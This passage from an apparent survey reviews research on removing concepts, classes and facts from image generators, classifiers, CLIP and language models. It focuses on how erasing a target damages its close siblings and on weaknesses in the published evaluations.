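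The ten targets provide little evidence about whether κ changes with level, because Wang and colleagues did not choose them for that purpose. None is clearly subordinate. "Fish" and "tree" come closest to being superordinate, and both have middling values of κ. Rosch and colleagues expected these two to be superordinate, but their students treated them as basic. The targets do show that κ can vary widely among concepts at roughly the same level.

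Comparing levels would also require a new rule for choosing candidates. If ancestors count as other concepts, κ is 1 for every concept that has an ancestor, because every labrador is a dog and every dog is an animal. The published values are lower partly because the candidate lists leave out words such as "animal". A version of κ that counted only siblings and more distant concepts would avoid this problem and would not count propagation as damage.

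### Subordinate targets with close siblings

Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) provide the missing evidence on subordinate targets in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*. They erased nine targets (three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds) from Stable Diffusion v1.4, one at a time. For each target, they tested the five classes whose pictures looked most similar, all of which the model should still be able to generate after the erasure. Most of these classes are siblings of the target, such as the Brittany spaniel for the Welsh springer spaniel.

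The table gives averages over the nine targets. The last column comes from a separate test on ten very different classes, including church, parachute and golf ball. The unedited model scored at least 85% on nearly all the similar classes and averaged 88% on the distant ones.

| Method | Target removed | Similar classes recognised | Distant classes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 100% | 2% | 64% |
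| ESD | 100% | 21% | 66% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92% | 2% | 44% |
| UCE | 99% | 45% | not tested |
| SPM | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Concept Ablation | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| FADE | 100% | 93% | 87% |

FADE is Thakral and colleagues' own method. Among the other six methods, those that reliably removed the target also destroyed at least half of the similar classes. UCE did this even though the researchers set it to preserve the broader category, such as "dog", so protecting a parent category evidently does not protect the target's siblings.

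The results for the Welsh springer spaniel show that damage can vary a great deal among breeds at the same depth of the hierarchy:

| Breed | Similarity to target | Unedited | ESD | SPM | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittany spaniel | 98.2 | 95% | 0% | 55% | 82% |
| English springer | 97.1 | 90% | 0% | 24% | 90% |
| English setter | 95.1 | 94% | 0% | 74% | 93% |
| Cocker spaniel | 95.1 | 99% | 40% | 84% | 99% |
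| Sussex spaniel | 93.6 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 100% |

The less similar breeds generally survived better, but visual similarity doesn't fully explain the results. After SPM erased "barn swallow", accuracy was 48% for the cliff swallow and 88% for the lazuli bunting, although the bunting looks more like the barn swallow by the researchers' measure. The cliff swallow is more closely related to the barn swallow, but their names also share a word. Thakral and colleagues found that after erasure with ESD and Receler, prompts for a cliff swallow or a tree swallow produced cliffs or trees, as if the edit had deleted the word "swallow".

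FADE reduces the damage by training on three goals at once. The first moves the target towards an empty concept. The second moves the model's response to the target's name away from pictures of the target and closer to pictures of its neighbours. The third preserves the model's responses to the five neighbours. The protection extended beyond those five, and accuracy stayed above 75% across the 100 most similar classes.

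It is less clear why FADE works. For the Welsh springer spaniel, dropping the goal that protects neighbours lowered accuracy on those neighbours from 92.6% to 80.2%, but lowered removal of the target much more, from 99.6% to 25.4%. The goals apparently depend on one another, so the results do not isolate the benefit of protecting neighbours.

FADE also scored lower with human judges than with the classifier. Forty volunteers judged the images and thought FADE had removed the target in 52% of cases and kept the similar classes in 70%. Part of the gap may be due to volunteers who could not tell spaniel breeds apart.

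Other researchers have tried editing only the part of the image where the target concept appears. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that this can still weaken similar categories, because choosing where to edit does not specify which concepts to keep.

These experiments support the prediction that subordinate concepts are easy to suppress but hard to separate from their siblings. ESD removed every subordinate target and left accuracy on similar classes at 21%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ESD removed 81% of the targets, which were mostly basic-level, and preserved 81% of their neighbours. But the two teams used different settings and scores, so a stronger edit could explain much of the difference.

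### "Dog" and "corgi" under the same method

Although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were studying the choice of anchor in *SELECT*, they come closer to a fair comparison of levels because they erased both "dog" and "corgi" with the same method (SPEED), settings and scoring. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the target, along with three other basic-level concepts.

| Anchor | Dog | Corgi | Cat | Pig | Banana |
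|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Empty prompt | 97.5% | 17.5% | 85% | 1.5% | 6% |
| "Ground" | 74.5% | 8% | 92% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chosen sibling | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With either fixed anchor, "dog" was far harder to suppress than "corgi", as we would expect if basic-level concepts are the most firmly established. But "pig" and "banana", which are also basic-level concepts, were even easier to remove than "corgi", so difficulty varies more within the basic level than between "dog" and "corgi". The gap between those two also nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues redirected "dog" to "cat" and "corgi" to "dachshund". The scoring may also make "corgi" look easier to remove than it is, since an edited picture can satisfy a broad label more easily than a narrow one.

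The same erasures provide a small test of collateral damage. With a chosen sibling as the anchor and several other neighbours protected, erasing dog lowered accuracy on its neighbours, such as wolf and raccoon, from 99.8% to 99.6%. The combined scores imply that erasing corgi, whose neighbours were other breeds, lowered accuracy on those breeds from 95.6% to about 92%. This fits the idea that erasing narrow concepts does more harm to their siblings, but the difference is small.

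Zhang and colleagues suggest that broad concepts are harder to suppress because erasing them depends on more of the network. To measure this, they copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an edited model into the original and recorded how much the target weakened. Most of the effect came from a few layers for "corgi" but was more spread out across layers for "dog". Across 100 objects, this spread correlated at 0.40 with how much of the target survived erasure, so it accounts for about 16% of the variation in survival.

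Those 100 objects include superordinate concepts such as "fruit", "vegetable" and "clothing" and narrow ones such as "corgi", but the researchers published only averages for the whole group. Separate results for each object would allow a rough comparison of all three levels.

Another experiment erased ten concepts using different types of anchor. With every type, close neighbours lost six to eleven times as much of their original score as random concepts did. Unrelated anchors suppressed the target and harmed its neighbours the most, while near-synonym anchors did both the least.

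### Changing the overlap itself

All of this evidence is correlational, and concepts that overlap heavily with their neighbours also differ from other concepts in many other ways. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the target the same and varied how much its representation overlapped with everything else in the model. They trained six small language models on the same English Wikipedia articles and then removed biology from each.

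To vary the overlap, the researchers reserved a small part of each network for biology. During some of the training, biology articles could change only that part, and the network had to process a sample of the other articles without it. The share of training that followed this procedure ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models. By three measures, biology was better separated from other subjects when that share was larger.

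Wybitul and colleagues then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. With two methods, the damage in the best-separated models was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model. With the third, it was lower by a factor of about 1.3, and the results for different models overlapped. One of the less separated models also did unexpectedly well with one method.

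This is the best evidence that overlap causes collateral damage, but the special training may have changed other things about the models, and biology is a field of knowledge rather than a category of objects. Training an image generator in the same way to separate corgis from other dogs would show whether "corgi" is hard to erase cleanly because it is narrow or because it overlaps with its siblings. If the separation prevented most of the damage to labradors, overlap would be the better explanation, since "corgi" would still be at the same level of the hierarchy.

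## Removing classes and subclasses from image classifiers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Researchers can arrange those labels in a tree before training, so they know which classes are siblings of the one they want to remove. Many classifiers are also small enough to retrain from scratch without pictures of that class. The retrained network shows how the model would behave if it had never learned the concept. Retraining a large image generator in this way would be far too expensive.

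### The same targets at two levels

CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. In a common design called CIFAR-20, researchers train a network on only the 20 superclass labels, then make it forget either a whole superclass or one of its five subclasses. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) tests both kinds of removal on five pairs: baby (in people), lamp (in electrical devices), mushroom (in vegetables), sea (in natural scenes) and rocket (in a group of vehicles). Most of these superclasses are superordinate concepts and most of the subclasses are basic-level ones, so the pairs don't show how hard subordinate concepts are to remove.

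Their method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), estimates how much the network's predictions depend on each weight. If a weight matters more than α times as much for the target's pictures as for the training set as a whole, SSD multiplies it by

β = min(λ · I_all / I_target, 1)

where the two I's are the weight's importance for all the pictures and for the target's. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 20 times as important for the target shrinks to a twentieth of its size.

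The table averages results over the five pairs for ResNet18, a small standard network on which SSD's settings were the same at both levels. Fine-tuning continues training without the target's pictures, and Amnesiac trains on those pictures with random wrong labels. Bad Teacher makes the network imitate an incompetent one on the target. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to cause errors, then repairs the network. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on everything except the target, in percentage points.

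| Method | Superclass still recognised | Subclass still recognised | Change elsewhere, superclass | Change elsewhere, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86% | 81% | | |
| Retrained without the target | 0% | 43% | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 37% | −9.8 | −10.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 6% | 36% | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| UNSIR | 58% | 68% | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 19% | −1.4 | −1.2 |
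| SSD | 0% | 17% | +0.3 | −1.9 |

The first two columns are not a fair comparison of how hard superclasses and subclasses are to remove. Every method appears to remove superclasses more completely, including retraining, which by definition removes both perfectly.

Only SSD shows a clear difference in collateral damage. In all five pairs, accuracy on the other classes fell when SSD removed the subclass and rose slightly when it removed the superclass. This fits the idea that a narrower target is harder to separate from what the network should keep, but SSD's settings may matter more than the target's level in the hierarchy. Foster and colleagues tuned SSD only on the rocket and vehicle targets. When they used the same settings to remove "baby" from a network trained on all 100 labels, accuracy on the other classes fell from 76% to 44%. Doubling α brought it back to 73%. The size of the target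 may also matter, since a superclass has five times as many pictures as a subclass.

### Why a retrained network still recognises the sea

The retrained networks' results for each subclass explain most of the gap in suppression:

| Forgotten subclass | Siblings | Original | Retrained, 20 labels | Retrained, 100 labels | SSD, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | cloud, forest, mountain, plain | 96% | 91% | 0% | 75% |
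| Baby | boy, girl, man, woman | 87% | 80% | 0% | 9% |
| Lamp | clock, keyboard, telephone, television | 73% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Rocket | lawn mower, streetcar, tank, tractor | 79% | 11% | 0% | 2% |
| Mushroom | apple, orange, pear, sweet pepper | 72% | 10% | 0% | 1% |

A network retrained without pictures of the sea still learns to label plains and clouds as natural scenes, and it gives most pictures of the sea the same label because they look similar. Rockets look little like tractors or tanks, so a network retrained without rockets classifies only 11% of them correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing.

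With all 100 labels, the retrained network never classifies sea images correctly, because it has had no examples of that label and never predicts it. The same is true of a removed superclass. A retrained network therefore scores 0% on a target whose correct label has no remaining members. If the label does have other members, the score depends on how much the target looks like them.

By this standard, 75% accuracy on the sea suggests that SSD removed too much. The gap is much larger for "baby", at 9% against 80%. Foster and colleagues cite a warning that such errors can have a "Streisand effect", where trying to hide something draws attention to it. If a network recognises other aircraft but classifies a Boeing as a mushroom, an observer can tell that someone has tampered with it.

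A mistake is less suspicious when it confuses closely related classes. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) removed "dog" from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using pictures of border collies, Boston terriers and other breeds. The removal was only partial, and most of the dogs that CLIP then misclassified were labeled as cats.

Matching a retrained network is not always the right goal. An engineer who wants a network to stop recognising babies at all would prefer 9% accuracy to 80%. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates privacy requests, which usually require a match with the retrained network, from requests to remove unwanted content, which may require accuracy as low as possible.

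### Damage hidden among the siblings

When SSD removed "baby" or "lamp", average accuracy on the 99 remaining classes fell by about three percentage points. That average could reflect a much larger loss on the removed class's four siblings. If the whole loss for "baby" had fallen on its siblings, their average accuracy would have dropped by about 79 points.

Foster and colleagues did not report accuracy on the siblings separately, but their superclass results allow a rough estimate. After SSD removed all people, accuracy on the other 95 classes was 82.3%. If removing only "baby" had left those 95 at 82.3% and reduced accuracy on the boy, girl, man and woman classes to zero, average accuracy on the 99 remaining classes would have been 79.0%. The actual figure was 79.3%. The same calculation for "lamp" predicts 79.8%, and the actual figure was 79.6%. SSD may therefore have removed almost the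 whole superclass in both cases. For "rocket" and "sea", the siblings seem to have kept roughly 70% accuracy. These estimates are imprecise, because an error of one point for the 95 classes would shift the siblings' figure by 24 points.

Cheng and colleagues criticise such averages for hiding damage to close relatives, and score siblings and more distant classes separately. Their method first raises the network's error on the target while holding the distant classes steady, and then repairs the damage to the siblings. Keeping the average error on the target constant during the repair does not guarantee that the target stays forgotten. Suppose four forgotten pictures each have an error of 3. If the repair changes the errors to 0.1, 0.1, 5.9 and 5.9, the average is still 3, but the network recognises two of the pictures again. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the whole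 distribution of errors. They sort the old and new errors, pair them in order and take the root mean square of the differences, which is 2.9 here.

*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* gives the siblings' scores for several methods. Its own method leaves the weights alone and changes the picture instead. For each subclass, it works out which small changes to the pixels most reduce the network's confidence in the correct superclass, and averages them over the subclass's pictures. To forget cockroaches, it combines the average for cockroaches, δ_forget, with the average for the other insects, δ_retain:

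p = ε_f · δ_forget − ε_r · δ_retain

The method tunes only the two strengths, ε_f and ε_r. It adds p, scaled to the image, whenever the network first predicts "insect". Subtracting the second term protects the sibling classes. Without that term, the network labelled a mantis as a feline.

The paper also proves conditions under which this works. With K superclasses, a picture loses its label if the network's probability for that label falls below 1/K, because another label is then more likely, and keeps it if the probability stays above one half. The guarantee covers only pictures on which the pixel changes have much the same effect as on the average picture.

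These are the results for ResNet18 with CIFAR-100's 20 superclass labels, averaged over the forgotten subclasses:

| Method | Forgotten subclass | Siblings | All remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| ERASE | 29% | 76% | 82% |
| Knowledge distillation | 27% | 77% | 78% |
| Gradient ascent and descent | 26% | 79% | 81% |
| DELETE | 18% | 41% | 78% |
| ERM-KTP | 16% | 26% | 52% |
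| Boundary unlearning | 10% | 27% | 61% |

Every method that reduced accuracy on the target class to below 20% also reduced accuracy on its sibling classes by at least half. This loss can be hard to see in an average over all remaining classes. With DELETE, that average fell by only five points, while accuracy on the siblings halved.

Results also varied greatly between targets, although all were at the same depth. With ERASE, the standard deviation was 18 points for the forgotten subclass and 14 for its siblings. The comparison doesn't include a retrained network, so some of this variation may come from targets like the sea, which a network can recognise without being trained on them. ERASE also leaves the original knowledge in the weights, where someone with access to the network might recover it.

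### Overlap without a hierarchy

If siblings suffer because they resemble the target, resemblance should make forgetting difficult even when the target is not a category. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested this before most of the work on overlap in image generators. They always removed 3,000 training pictures but varied how much those pictures overlapped with the rest inside the network. Their entanglement score is

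ES = (spread of the forgotten set + spread of the retained set) / (separation between the sets)

where the spread is the average squared distance from a set's own centre, and the separation is the average squared distance of the two centres from the centre of all the data. Unlike the entanglement coefficient for image generators, it does not measure how much of the target's region other concepts occupy.

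To create different degrees of overlap, Zhao and colleagues ranked the pictures by their distance from the overall centre and took sets from different parts of the ranking. For CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten classes, the scores averaged 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then rated each method by how closely its network matched a retrained one:

ToW = (1 − d_forget)(1 − d_retain)(1 − d_test)

Each d is the difference in accuracy between the two networks on the forgotten, retained or test pictures. A perfect match scores 1.

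All the methods did worse with high overlap than with lower overlap. Those that train on wrong labels did especially badly, probably because pushing one picture towards a wrong label also pushes its neighbours towards that label. Wybitul and colleagues point out that this design changes which pictures the network has to forget, so other properties of the pictures could explain part of the result. Their own experiment on language models avoided this problem.

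Zhao and colleagues also found that memorised pictures are harder for most methods to remove. A picture's memorisation score is the chance that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance that it does so after training without it. The same subtraction for whole subclasses gives 5 points for the sea (96% minus 91%) and 69 for the rocket. The network has little to unlearn about the sea because it can learn most of what it needs from the sea's sibling subclasses.

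Zhao and colleagues found that methods based on wrong labels tend to make a network forget too much when it has not memorised the pictures. Foster and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Amnesiac, which uses random labels, cut accuracy to 47% on pictures of the sea and 38% on pictures of babies, far below the retrained network's accuracy.

The first two factors of ToW also allow a fairer comparison of the two levels in Foster and colleagues' experiment, because they do not reward a method for going below the retrained network. Averaged over the five pairs, the product is:

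| Method | Superclass | Subclass |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Amnesiac | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| UNSIR | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Three methods came closer to the results of retraining when removing superclasses than when removing subclasses, one did about equally well at both levels, and UNSIR did much better with subclasses. Which level scores higher therefore depends on the method. UNSIR scored low on superclasses because it removed too little, while SSD and Amnesiac lost points on subclasses mostly because they removed too much.

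### Losing the breed but keeping the dog

After removing a concept from CLIP, researchers can test separately whether the model still identifies a corgi as a corgi and as a dog, by having it classify the same picture among breed names and then among broader names. A network with only superclass labels allows only the second test. However, researchers cannot compare the results with those of a CLIP model retrained without the concept, because CLIP's training data are unavailable.

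In *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, Tan and Gong (2025) made CLIP forget dog breeds but keep the broader groups they belong to, such as retrievers and setters. They used 99 breeds in 14 groups. Their method lowers a picture's match with its own breed until another breed scores higher by a set margin. Two further loss terms keep CLIP's preferences among the groups and among the other breeds close to the original. In a separate test, they removed whole groups together with all their breeds.

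| Request | Target breeds | Groups of the target breeds | Other breeds | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten breeds, before | 93% | 86% | 66% | 51% |
| Ten breeds, after | 2% | 88% | 55% | 48% |
| Ten breeds, after plain gradient ascent | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Whole groups, before | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |
| Whole groups, after | 8% | 11% | 60% | 52% |

After the edit, CLIP almost never named the right breed for a Labrador or a golden retriever, but it identified the groups as well as before. Plain gradient ascent, which only pushes the model away from the correct breed, destroyed both abilities. The result for cars was similar. Accuracy on nine forgotten car models, such as the Audi A7, fell from 92% to 2%, while accuracy on their broader categories fell only from 93% to 88%. Accuracy on other car models fell from 71% to 59%, so the unintended loss was again greatest for classes at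 the target's own level.

Tan and Gong conclude that groups are harder to remove cleanly than breeds, because their method's combined score for forgetting and preservation was 90.8 for groups and 95.2 for breeds. But five of the nine methods they tested scored higher on groups. The tests also differ, since the model must keep the parent in the breed test but lose it in the group test.

How confidently CLIP recognised the targets mattered at least as much. Other breeds kept 83% of their original accuracy when CLIP forgot the breeds it recognised most confidently, and 94% when it forgot those it recognised least confidently. When it forgot whole groups, they kept 89%. "Retriever" is also a subordinate concept, one step below "dog", so this comparison does not involve the basic level.

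In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the opposite aim. They wanted CLIP to stop matching marmosets with "monkey" while still matching three other kinds of monkey with it. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on marmosets from 51% to zero, but also reduced it on the other monkeys from 55% to 1%. When they removed box turtles from "turtle" in the same way, accuracy on the other turtles fell from 70% to 13%.

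Training only on the marmoset's siblings, the other monkeys, raised accuracy on them to 87%, but accuracy across ImageNet fell from 60% to 26%. Protecting a target's siblings therefore does not guarantee that more distant concepts survive. Zhang and colleagues did better by editing only the layers that matter more for the target than for its siblings, retraining on the siblings and blending the result with the original weights. Accuracy was then 0% on marmosets, 50% on the siblings and 55% across ImageNet. CLIP searches for either "monkey" or "marmoset" also no longer returned pictures of marmosets.

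Whether a classifier should still count a marmoset as a monkey after the marmoset class is removed depends partly on what the engineer wants. Tan and Gong would score Zhang and colleagues' result as damage to the parent class, while the ERASE paper would score Tan and Gong's result as a failure to forget. Anyone comparing levels of the hierarchy would have to choose one rule and report both labels.

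### Forgotten pictures and forgotten concepts

A model can also score low on the target because it has forgotten one kind of picture rather than the concept. Zhang and colleagues used the small, blurry pictures in CIFAR-10 to make CLIP forget "airplane". Accuracy on those pictures fell from 81% to 8%, but accuracy on ImageNet's airplanes fell only from 54% to 50%. They present this as precise forgetting, which is accurate if the aim was to remove a particular set of images, but it did not erase the concept "airplane".

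Tan and Gong found the same weakness in their own method. They removed dog breeds using ImageNet pictures, then tested CLIP on Oxford Pets, a separate dataset of cat and dog pictures. CLIP still recognised the forgotten breeds 72% of the time, compared with 99% before the edit. Gradient ascent with a term to preserve the broader group reduced this to 12%, but accuracy on the other breeds fell from 92% to 59%. Oxford Pets has fewer names to choose from, which makes the right breed easier to pick and may explain part of the apparent recovery.

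## Removing general and specific knowledge from language models

Unlearning "dog" removes a label from a classifier. Language models have no fixed list of labels, and most unlearning experiments on them remove facts instead, such as a person's date of birth. Researchers can still compare broad targets, such as a whole subject, with narrow ones, such as a single statement, but this is a different kind of hierarchy from "animal", "dog" and "corgi".

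### Changing one fact at three levels

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three levels of knowledge in 13 open language models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to build a knowledge graph (a network of things and the relations between them) for each of biology, economics, history and physics. They also used it to sort the nodes into roots (broad ideas), intermediate nodes (subtopics) and leaves (specific entities or cases). They then trained each model on 1 to 10,000 examples from one level at a time.

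They tested two operations, editing and unlearning. Editing replaces one fact with another, so that a model gives 1955 instead of 1953 as the year scientists discovered DNA's double helix. Unlearning is meant to leave the model with no particular answer. In their general formula, both operations minimise the same sum:

error on answers that should change + penalty for changing other answers + penalty for changing the weights

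The two operations differ only in the desired answer. But in the experiments, unlearning also trained the models on a replacement fact, because Luo and colleagues think this is closer to how people update models in practice. A model that gives the wrong year for the double helix still has the concept of DNA, so neither operation erases a concept.

Two measures describe how far a change spreads to related questions. The collateral change ratio is the average difference between a model's answers before and after editing or unlearning. Residual retention is the share of answers that stay the same. A high collateral change ratio after editing counts as over-spreading, and high residual retention after unlearning counts as under-spreading, which is similar to poor propagation.

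If the difference is only whether an answer changed, the two measures always add up to 1. For example, a model that changes 40 of 100 related answers has a collateral change ratio of 0.4 and a residual retention of 0.6. The problem could be the 40 changed answers or the 60 unchanged ones, depending on which answers should have changed, and neither measure accounts for this.

In practice, Luo and colleagues replaced both measures with accuracy on questions that require an extra step of reasoning. They measured over-spreading after editing as 1 minus accuracy, and under-spreading after unlearning as accuracy. A model that guessed among four options would score 75% for over-spreading and 25% for under-spreading, even if neither editing nor unlearning had any effect, so these scores are hard to trust as evidence that editing spreads too far and unlearning does not spread far enough.

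Their results on open-ended questions are better evidence. After editing, they found unwanted changes to related facts in 35% of cases and incomplete forgetting in 20%, compared with 15% and 35% after unlearning. Unlearning would then resemble superclass erasure in image generators, which often left the superclass's members intact.

### Are leaves easier to change than roots?

Luo and colleagues' detailed scores do not support their claims that maximum accuracy is lower at the root and that leaves can reach near-perfect accuracy with fewer examples. The table averages the scores over the four subjects, and random guessing would give 25%. AlphaEdit and MEND are editing methods, and ReLearn and gradient ascent are unlearning methods.

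| Method and number of examples | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 27% | 28% | about 25% |
| AlphaEdit, best score at any number | 36% | 35% | 36% |
| MEND, 1,000 | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| MEND, 10,000 | 18% | 17% | 35% |
| ReLearn, 1,000 | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Gradient ascent, 10,000 | 16% | 20% | 16% |

The ReLearn row leaves out two Mistral and two Gemma models. Their published unlearning scores are almost identical to their editing scores, which looks like a copying error.

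With AlphaEdit, the main editing method, the highest scores at the three levels were almost the same. The highest leaf score was 83%, for one of the Mistral models after a single example about economics, and it fell to 4% after ten examples. Leaves had an advantage with MEND, mostly because scores at the other two levels fell when the number of examples rose to 10,000, but no leaf score was above 54%.

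The AlphaEdit and ReLearn scores are also very noisy. Nearly all are multiples of 1/24, so each score seems to be based on only 24 questions, and one more correct answer would raise it by about four percentage points.

A more basic problem with comparing the levels is that the test questions were probably the same at all three, and only the training examples differed. Unlearning with a single example should barely change a model, and after it, eight of the nine models in the ReLearn row had exactly the same scores at all three levels in every subject. That would be very unlikely if the questions differed between levels. If the questions were the same, the experiment compares ways of teaching a model a new fact, not how easily different kinds of knowledge can change.

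ReLearn also had little measurable effect. The average score was 17% after one example and 17% to 18% after 1,000.

### Which edits had larger side effects?

Luo and colleagues contradict themselves about where edits spread too far. They write in the introduction that this happens especially at higher nodes, but in the results section that it happens especially at lower ones. The data mostly support the results section.

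One of their measures is the distance between a model's internal representations before and after editing. They put it on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest change for that model family. The averages over the four subjects after 1,000 examples were:

| Model family | Root | Intermediate | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

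In both families, leaf edits caused the largest change in every subject.

Leaf edits also did more damage to unrelated knowledge, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Leaving out the Mistral and Gemma models again gives 36 combinations of model and subject at each level. After 1,000 examples, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing in five combinations for the root, seven for intermediate nodes and nine for leaves. All but two of these collapses happened in the two smallest Llama models, so the difference between levels may not apply to larger models.

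Neither measure shows whether the damage was concentrated in related facts, which is what over-spreading means. The leaf examples may also have changed the models more because they covered more topics. For DNA, they included questions about medicine, forensic science, agriculture and anthropology, while many of the root examples were only about what the double helix is and who discovered it.

### Broader questions are not broader categories

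The DNA examples suggest that the three levels are broader and narrower questions about one fact. The root question is what the double helix is, the intermediate question is how it changed molecular biology, and the leaf question is how it affected forensic science. Forensic science is not a kind of double helix the way a corgi is a kind of dog, so the levels do not correspond to superordinate, basic-level and subordinate concepts.

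GPT-4o's labels are sometimes inconsistent too. The list of root questions includes one about the year of the discovery, but the sample prompt for writing leaf questions gives that date as an example of a specific fact.

The subject mattered much more than the level. After 1,000 examples with MEND, the leaf score was 54% for economics and 15% for history, while leaves scored only about five points higher than roots on average. Sakata and colleagues also found that a concept's domain mattered more than its level when they steered language models. However, Luo and colleagues changed one fact at a time and built all the questions around it, so the gap between economics and history may reflect the particular facts rather than the subjects as a whole.

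### Removing a domain or a single statement

Other researchers remove broader and narrower bodies of knowledge, which is closer to the question of a concept's level in a hierarchy. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish domain-level forgetting, such as removing everything about Harry Potter, from instance-level forgetting, such as removing the statement that Ron is 16 years old. They argue that in both cases the model should also forget paraphrases that never appeared in its training data.

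*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) adds a level in between, where the target is every fact about one entity, such as the actor Jackie Chan.

These levels are nested by subject matter rather than by kind. For example, Ron's age is a fact within the broader subject of Harry Potter.

Xu and colleagues also developed BiForget, a method for producing the text that a model should unlearn. For a domain, they ask the model itself to list relevant characters or ideas and write about them. They then use prompts designed to get past its safeguards, and look for text that it seems to have memorised. For a single statement, they only ask for paraphrases. New paraphrases usually added little after the first round, whereas the Harry Potter set grew to 4,122 passages of 128 tokens each.

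OBLIVIATE was the only unlearning algorithm they tested on all three of the targets below. With text from BiForget, its results were:

| Target | Result on material to forget | Result on material to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0 on knowledge questions (28.9 for a retrained model) | 15.6 (74.5 for a retrained model) |
| Biosecurity | 24% accuracy (71% before) | 61% on MMLU (64% before) |
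| 1% of the facts about fictional authors | 0.92 for forgetting, where 1 is ideal | 0.65 for general usefulness |

Removing Harry Potter destroyed most of what the model should have kept, while removing biosecurity barely affected general knowledge. Part of this difference must come from the tests, since the Harry Potter test covered specific material the model was meant to keep and the biosecurity test was a general exam. Because the models differed as well as the tests, we can't conclude from these results whether a broad domain is harder to remove cleanly than a single fact.

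The score of zero for Harry Potter is also too low if the goal is to match a retrained model, which still answered some of the questions correctly. The classifiers that lost almost all ability to recognise babies had the same problem.

The choice of text strongly affected how well OBLIVIATE removed knowledge of the fictional authors. It scored only 0.08 for forgetting with the standard question-and-answer pairs, but 0.92 with paraphrases from BiForget, and its usefulness score was 0.65 both times. An experimenter who used varied text for broad targets and fixed templates for narrow ones could easily mistake this effect for an effect of the target's level in the hierarchy.

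### Facts that a model can work out again

A model may be able to reconstruct a fact after unlearning it. *UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that a patient called John has diabetes. If the model retains the facts that John needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes, it can infer the diagnosis.

To test this, they invented 12 people with 10 attributes each. Each attribute had a target fact and a related fact that could help a model infer the target, making 120 facts of each kind. They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7b-chat on the facts and used gradient ascent to remove them.

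A copy that had learned only the target facts forgot them better than one that had also learned the related facts. A copy that had learned both sets forgot the target facts better when Wang and colleagues removed both sets than when they removed only the target facts. Its general ability was about the same either way.

They conclude that models use related facts to reconstruct what they have forgotten. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the models do this. Learning twice as many facts about each person may have made the target facts harder to remove, and unlearning both sets involved twice as much material. A useful control would replace the related facts with an equal number of facts about the same people that do not help a model infer the targets.

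Related facts are hard to list for a real model, so Wang and colleagues suggest exaggerating the original unlearning step instead. If v is the change in the weights from unlearning the target, their method makes the new weights

θ_new = θ_old + (1 + α)v

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. The method relies on related facts responding to similar changes in the weights. Suppose v has a length of 10 and its cosine with the direction that weakens a related fact is 0.6. Ordinary unlearning then moves the weights 6 units in that direction, and setting α to 0.5 increases this to 9. For a fact with a cosine of 0.1, the movement increases only from 1 to 1.5.

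The formula does not distinguish between similar facts that support the target and similar facts the model should keep. If the target is a fact about corgis, the larger step could also remove facts about labradors. With plain gradient ascent, increasing α improved forgetting at first and then made it worse, probably because the model had forgotten too much.

The method also helped less as the target grew. Wang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a standard benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. When the target was 1% of the data, one unlearning method reached almost ideal forgetting with little loss of general ability. When the target was 10%, the method improved results only slightly or not at all. The larger target contained more facts of the same kind, so size can make unlearning harder even when the facts are equally specific.

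### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a more selective method, which searches for chains of facts from which the model can recover the target, then removes a minimal set of facts that breaks every chain. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) also uses a graph of supporting facts, which it builds by having GPT-4.1 split answers into simple statements.

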